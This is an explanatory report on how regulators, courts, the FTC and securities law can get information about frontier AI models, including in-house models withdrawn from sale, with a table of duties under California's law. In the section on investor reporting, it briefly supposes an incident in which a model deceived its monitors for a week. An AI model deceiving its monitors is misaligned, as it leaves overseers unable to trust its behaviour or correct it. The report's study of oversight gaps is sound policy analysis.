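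California lets a developer submit its internal-use summaries quarterly or on "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the state in writing. The EU's code requires an update when a model's abilities change materially, which suits a changing system better than a fixed schedule, but the provider decides what is material. Illinois's audit adds an outside check, but an auditor who visits in June can't vouch for changes made to the model by September.

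To demand documents about a model, an official has to know that the model exists and that the law covers it, which is often what the official is trying to find out about an unsold model. Kwon and Casper think that under the federal bill, a company could run a very capable in-house system for years and be caught only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released it.

New York's registration rule will reveal which companies are large frontier developers, but not which models they run. Illinois's audit is a bigger change, because Kwon and Casper had found no independent verification in either of the earlier state laws. California has also begun to develop outside checks. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says that Newsom signed a law that month to certify independent organisations that review AI for safety risks. Certification makes it easier to find a competent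 reviewer but does not require a company to hire one.

Kwon and Casper may underestimate what regulators can find out. Even without a register, officials could identify the likely companies from their chip orders and data centres, though they could not tell what the finished models could do. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own safeguards and government bodies checking their claims. Ziosi adds that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) made the related criticism that the law's transparency measures would not give the public full visibility.

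### What a company owes its customers

Laws that aren't specific to AI can also force a seller to disclose information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, as part of an inquiry that began that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

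Selling to customers may thus give the government a way to learn about a company's models that aren't for sale. Several of the known incidents involved unreleased models, or released models without their usual safeguards. If a company told customers that it kept dangerous behaviour under control, the results of its internal tests could help show whether that was true. The FTC normally keeps the documents it collects confidential, so the public may see only a complaint or a settlement, and perhaps neither.

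A firm without customers is harder to investigate on these grounds, because nobody has relied on its promises when buying. But the FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions. Another agency might have reason to investigate a firm that uses AI for trading.

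### What comes out in court

A user who sues can get internal documents that subscribers don't get. In American lawsuits, each side usually has to give the other relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. Adam Raine's parents, for example, alleged in their complaint that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If so, their case revealed something about the company's monitoring that ordinary users couldn't have seen. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It filed the chats it relied on under seal, so the public couldn't check them.

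Courts often restrict who can examine evidence. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, judges ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. That is far more than most researchers could collect, but only people working on the case can examine them. The publishers sued as copyright holders, not as customers, but the evidence exists only because so many people used the product.

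Settlements can end disclosure altogether. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, avoiding a trial where the evidence could have come out. A seller's contract with its customers may also keep disputes out of court. OpenAI's terms send most disputes with American consumers to arbitration, which is usually private.

A firm can be sued even if it sells no access to its models. Elon Musk sued OpenAI as a co-founder and donor rather than as a customer, and the case made testimony and internal messages public. A company could also sue if another firm's in-house model damaged its computers. But a firm with millions of customers has far more potential plaintiffs, and people outside the firm are more likely to have evidence of the harm.

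### What a company owes its investors

Anthropic had to file its prospectus because American securities law requires a company offering shares to the public to describe its business and main risks and to provide audited accounts. Investors can sue over materially false statements or omissions.

The same duties would apply to a listed company that used AI only for itself. For example, when the trading firm Virtu Financial filed to go public in 2014, it disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. Competitors could infer that its software worked extremely well, although the filing didn't reveal the trading rules.

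A listed company must also keep reporting, and rules from 2023 require it to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An incident is material if investors would care about it. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, an incident in which a model deceived its monitors for a week might not be material, especially if the company fixed the problem cheaply.

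Companies can avoid most of this disclosure by raising money privately. Safe Superintelligence, for example, needed no prospectus. A private fundraising in the United States typically requires a short public form with the amount raised and the names of the company's leaders. The form doesn't have to describe the technology or its risks.

### One model, before and after it leaves the market

Suppose a Californian company has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2026 the company earns $200 million a month by selling access, for a total of $2.4 billion that year. At the end of February 2027 it closes the API and starts using the model to design drugs, which won't bring in any money for years, so its revenue for 2027 is $400 million.

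| Duty | On sale, 2026 | In-house, rest of 2027 | In-house, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public transparency report on new versions (California) | Yes | No | No |
| Public safety framework (California) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidential summary of internal-use risks (California) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidential report of a critical safety incident (California) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed report to the EU's AI Office under the code | Yes, if it signed the code and sells in the EU | Unclear | Unclear |
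| Answers to the FTC about its treatment of customers | On request | On request, about past sales | On request, about past sales |
| Prospectus and regular reports to investors | If it offers shares to the public | If it offers shares to the public | If it offers shares to the public |

When the company closes the API, it no longer has to publish a transparency report on each new version, however capable. It remains a large frontier developer for the rest of 2027 because California's definition uses the previous year's revenue, but in January 2028 it falls below the $500 million threshold. It can then take down its safety framework and stop sending the state summaries of its internal risks, though its model may be far more powerful than the one it sold. It is still barred from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and from retaliating against employees who report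 serious dangers, but it no longer has to make regular statements that anyone could check.

Revenue from any source counts towards the threshold, so a company with enough revenue can be covered even if it never sells access to its model. Jane Street, whose trading revenue is far above $500 million, would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a big enough general-purpose model. A program that only forecasts share prices would not count, because the law covers models built for a wide range of tasks.

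If Safe Superintelligence trained a model above California's threshold and sold nothing, it would have to report a critical safety incident, but it would not have to provide the state with a framework or a summary of internal risks. Those two duties depend on revenue, which doesn't include money from investors.
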